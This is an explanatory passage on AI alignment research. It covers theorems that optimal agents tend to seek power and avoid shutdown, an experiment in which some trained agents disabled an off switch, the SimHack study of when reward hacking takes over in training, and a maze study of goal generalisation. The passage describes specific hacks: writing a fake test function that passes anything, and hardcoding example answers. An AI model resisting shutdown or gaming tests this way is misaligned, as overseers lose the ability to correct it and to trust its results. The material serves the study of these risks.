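Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in its final form in 2021, proved a version that doesn't need random rewards. They start from any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging them among the states. With four different rewards on the four end states, there are 24 arrangements. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. In general, the larger set of outcomes is best in at least as many arrangements as the smaller one, under these conditions:

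- The environment has finitely many states and actions, the learner can see the full state, and rewards depend only on the state.
- The strategy maximises average reward in the long run.
- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger.
- The two sets share no states with any other outcome that could be the best one.

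Shutdown is a special case. If a system stays off once it is switched off, shutdown leads to a single end state, while staying on usually leaves many other outcomes open. For most arrangements of the rewards, a strategy that maximises average reward therefore avoids being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends the game, while one who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

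Turner and colleagues use *power* to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a state's power by the return the best strategy can collect from it, averaged over many possible rewards and adjusted for the length of the future. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an end state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a choice between two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

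The action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first has only a 1/3 probability of being best. The same numbers arise if the first action keeps three end states open but reaches two of them by a longer route, while the second goes straight to those two. If only end states give reward and the discount factor γ is just below 1, the first action is best only when the third end state has the highest reward.

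A common objection is that trained systems need not be optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned strategies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expected their main conclusions to hold anyway. The off-switch experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone, while agents trained with evolution strategies disabled it under the same rules.

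Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replied in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a proof that doesn't assume optimality. It covers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into behaviour. Given two sets of outcomes, one larger than the other, the procedure is *retargetable* if every setting that leads to the smaller set can be rearranged into one that leads to the larger. If each of those settings has n such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings lead to the larger set.

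A procedure can be retargetable without being intelligent. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1, so Pac-Man survives under five of the six settings. A procedure that sends Pac-Man into the ghost under every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The reply removes the assumption of optimality but still gives every setting equal weight. Designers can deliberately look for one of the few rewards that make accepting shutdown the best strategy, and the count doesn't show how often they will succeed. Turner and colleagues made this point themselves, adding that such rewards may be hard to specify. If the designer already knows the reward, the share of other rewards that favour survival is irrelevant, because only the best strategy under the known reward matters.

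It is also uncertain whether real training is retargetable in the required sense. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be, since a useful method has to work for many different goals. They also concede that a reward function may describe a trained system's aims only loosely, as Turner had argued in his essay on what reward strengthens. The theorems are best read as a reason to expect pressure towards keeping options open when little is known about a system's aims, but they don't give the probability that a particular system will resist shutdown.

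### Simulating when hacking takes over

Theorems about possible rewards can't show when a behaviour will appear during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict this for reward hacking from records of earlier training runs. It defines the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole.

Their models learned to solve programming problems in environments with one of two known loopholes. In the first, the instructions mention but don't show a function that will test the code, so the model can write its own version that passes anything. In the second, a solution earns full reward if it passes the few examples shown in the problem, so the model can store those answers instead of solving the problem.

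A model's starting behaviour predicted the onset of hacking poorly. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark than models that had hardly hacked. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate (the size of each update) also had a large effect on the onset, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

SimHack ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, which it first estimates by sampling from the untrained model. It then repeats this loop:

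1. Take the next few problems in the planned order.
2. Draw the planned number of attempts at each problem at random, using the current probabilities.
3. Compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, and use the results to update the probabilities for every problem in the set.

In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, as fitness does in the replicator equation, and β adds new tendencies. Both depend on the attempts just drawn. SimHack learns how they do so from a few completed *reference runs*, by finding the values that best predict the behaviour recorded at each step. The actual program applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over time. Unlike the replicator equation, it also lets a successful hack on one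 problem make hacking more likely on others. Because the attempts are random, repeating the whole simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

A model often finds its first hack by chance. If it hacks a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including at least one hack, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance. This may explain why hacking became dominant sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem.

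Training reinforces a hack most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve, because the reinforcement depends on how the other attempts at the same problem score. The training method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for the problem, and divides by the standard deviation. In these environments, code that runs but fails earns 0.5, and a correct solution or a successful hack earns 3.5. If one hack succeeds among 16 attempts and the rest fail, the hack's adjusted reward is about 3.9. If eight of the other attempts are correct and seven fail, it is about 0.9.

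Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over early when training moved from easy problems to hard ones, and they give a similar explanation. This popular order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

They collected 325 training runs of two small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, under 33 combinations of settings. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model. They then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight combinations of settings and compared each prediction with ten real runs.

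| Basis of the prediction | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs with the same settings | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The rank correlation measures how well each method ordered the eight combinations from earliest to latest onset, where 1 is a perfect ordering. SimHack scored higher than five real runs, partly because onsets vary so much that five runs are a small sample. It also used less processor time. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model.

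The average error makes SimHack look slightly more accurate than it is, because it includes one combination, with a low learning rate, where both methods had an error of exactly zero. This was probably because hacking never took over before training ended. Over the other seven combinations, SimHack's average error was 12.9%. Its advantage also nearly disappeared when it had to predict an early onset, defined as the step by which only 20% of runs would have started hacking. A cautious designer may care more about that step than about the median.

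Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose an order for the problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and ran real training with them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four standard orders, which would move a takeover at step 100 to about step 197. The share of correct, honest solutions before the onset of hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

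This delays hacking but leaves the loophole open, so the designer still has to stop training in time. The comparison also covers only four orders on each side. It doesn't include hand-made orders that SimHack rejected, so some of the delay may come from the researchers' own ideas about what would help.

SimHack can also identify problems from which hacking is likely to spread. In the environment with visible examples, one such problem was about colouring a grid, and the model hardcoded answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for every other size. Obvious hardcoding like this was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training. Counting the most common faults at the start would not have predicted this.

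SimHack's main limit is that it needs reference runs on the same problems with the same loophole, and a reliable way to label each attempt as a hack or not. It can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen, or one that the labels miss. Both models were small, so it is unclear how well reference runs would predict the training of a much larger model, which might find exploits that a small one never tries.

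### Predicting goals from training history

SimHack predicts behaviour on the problems used in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used simple mazes to study how to predict what an agent will pursue elsewhere. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with random walls and an object to reach, such as a red cross or a black ring. The agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

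The objects came in three colours and four shapes, making 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each combination, then trained copies of these agents on a second object. They also trained other agents in mazes that contained a worthless second object, which brought the total to 298 agents.

They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times. Training had not determined which object an agent should choose in most of these pairs, so its choices could have been erratic.

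Instead, they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of cases, excluding near-ties. Because the scores come from watching the trained agent, this tests whether its choices are consistent but does not yet forecast them from training.

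The agents' preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents still tended to pursue features of their first object after a second stage of training that never rewarded those features. If the two objects shared a feature, its influence grew, and the agent learned less about the second object's new features. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that is later added to the light.

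*Latent policy gradients*, Brown and Young's method, predicts such preferences from the training history alone. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. It then simulates training by raising the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target.

Suppose the target is 1, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each. If training then switches to a black cross, the cross shape already gives the object a value of 0.5. The simulation divides the remaining 0.5 equally between "black" and "cross."

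| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the third row, "red" keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage lowers it, and "black" gains only half of what it would have gained without the earlier training. If this agent later chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it should choose the red one slightly more often, even though its most recent training rewarded only black objects.

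The full method also estimates how easily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. The fitted strength of "cross" was about twice that of "red" and more than five times that of "black," which was also the colour of the walls. The method uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, while each agent's neural network has 4.8 million.

Brown and Young measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual choices, including the cases where an agent reached neither object. A lower divergence means a better fit.

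| Prediction | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Latest goal only | 0.204 |
| All goals, order ignored | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row is the best result that any scores of this kind could achieve, and the method closes nearly four fifths of the gap between guessing and that limit. With near-ties left out, it predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only how often the agent reached one object relative to the other. The method had been fitted to these agents, but it did almost as well on training histories left out of the fit, with a divergence of 0.153. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than guessing did, with a divergence of 0.185 against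 0.378.

An agent's earlier goals matter, since predictions from the latest goal alone were much worse. The order of the goals made little difference on average, but it had strong effects in particular cases where two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young suggest that their method may not yet fully capture these effects.

All the agents used the same learning method and type of neural network, and each training history was run only once. The mazes also made prediction easier, because every object was a combination of ten features that the researchers could list in advance. Nobody has such a list for a language model. To predict reward-seeking, the list might have to include abstract features such as "what the grader rewards," and the values of the features might not simply add up.
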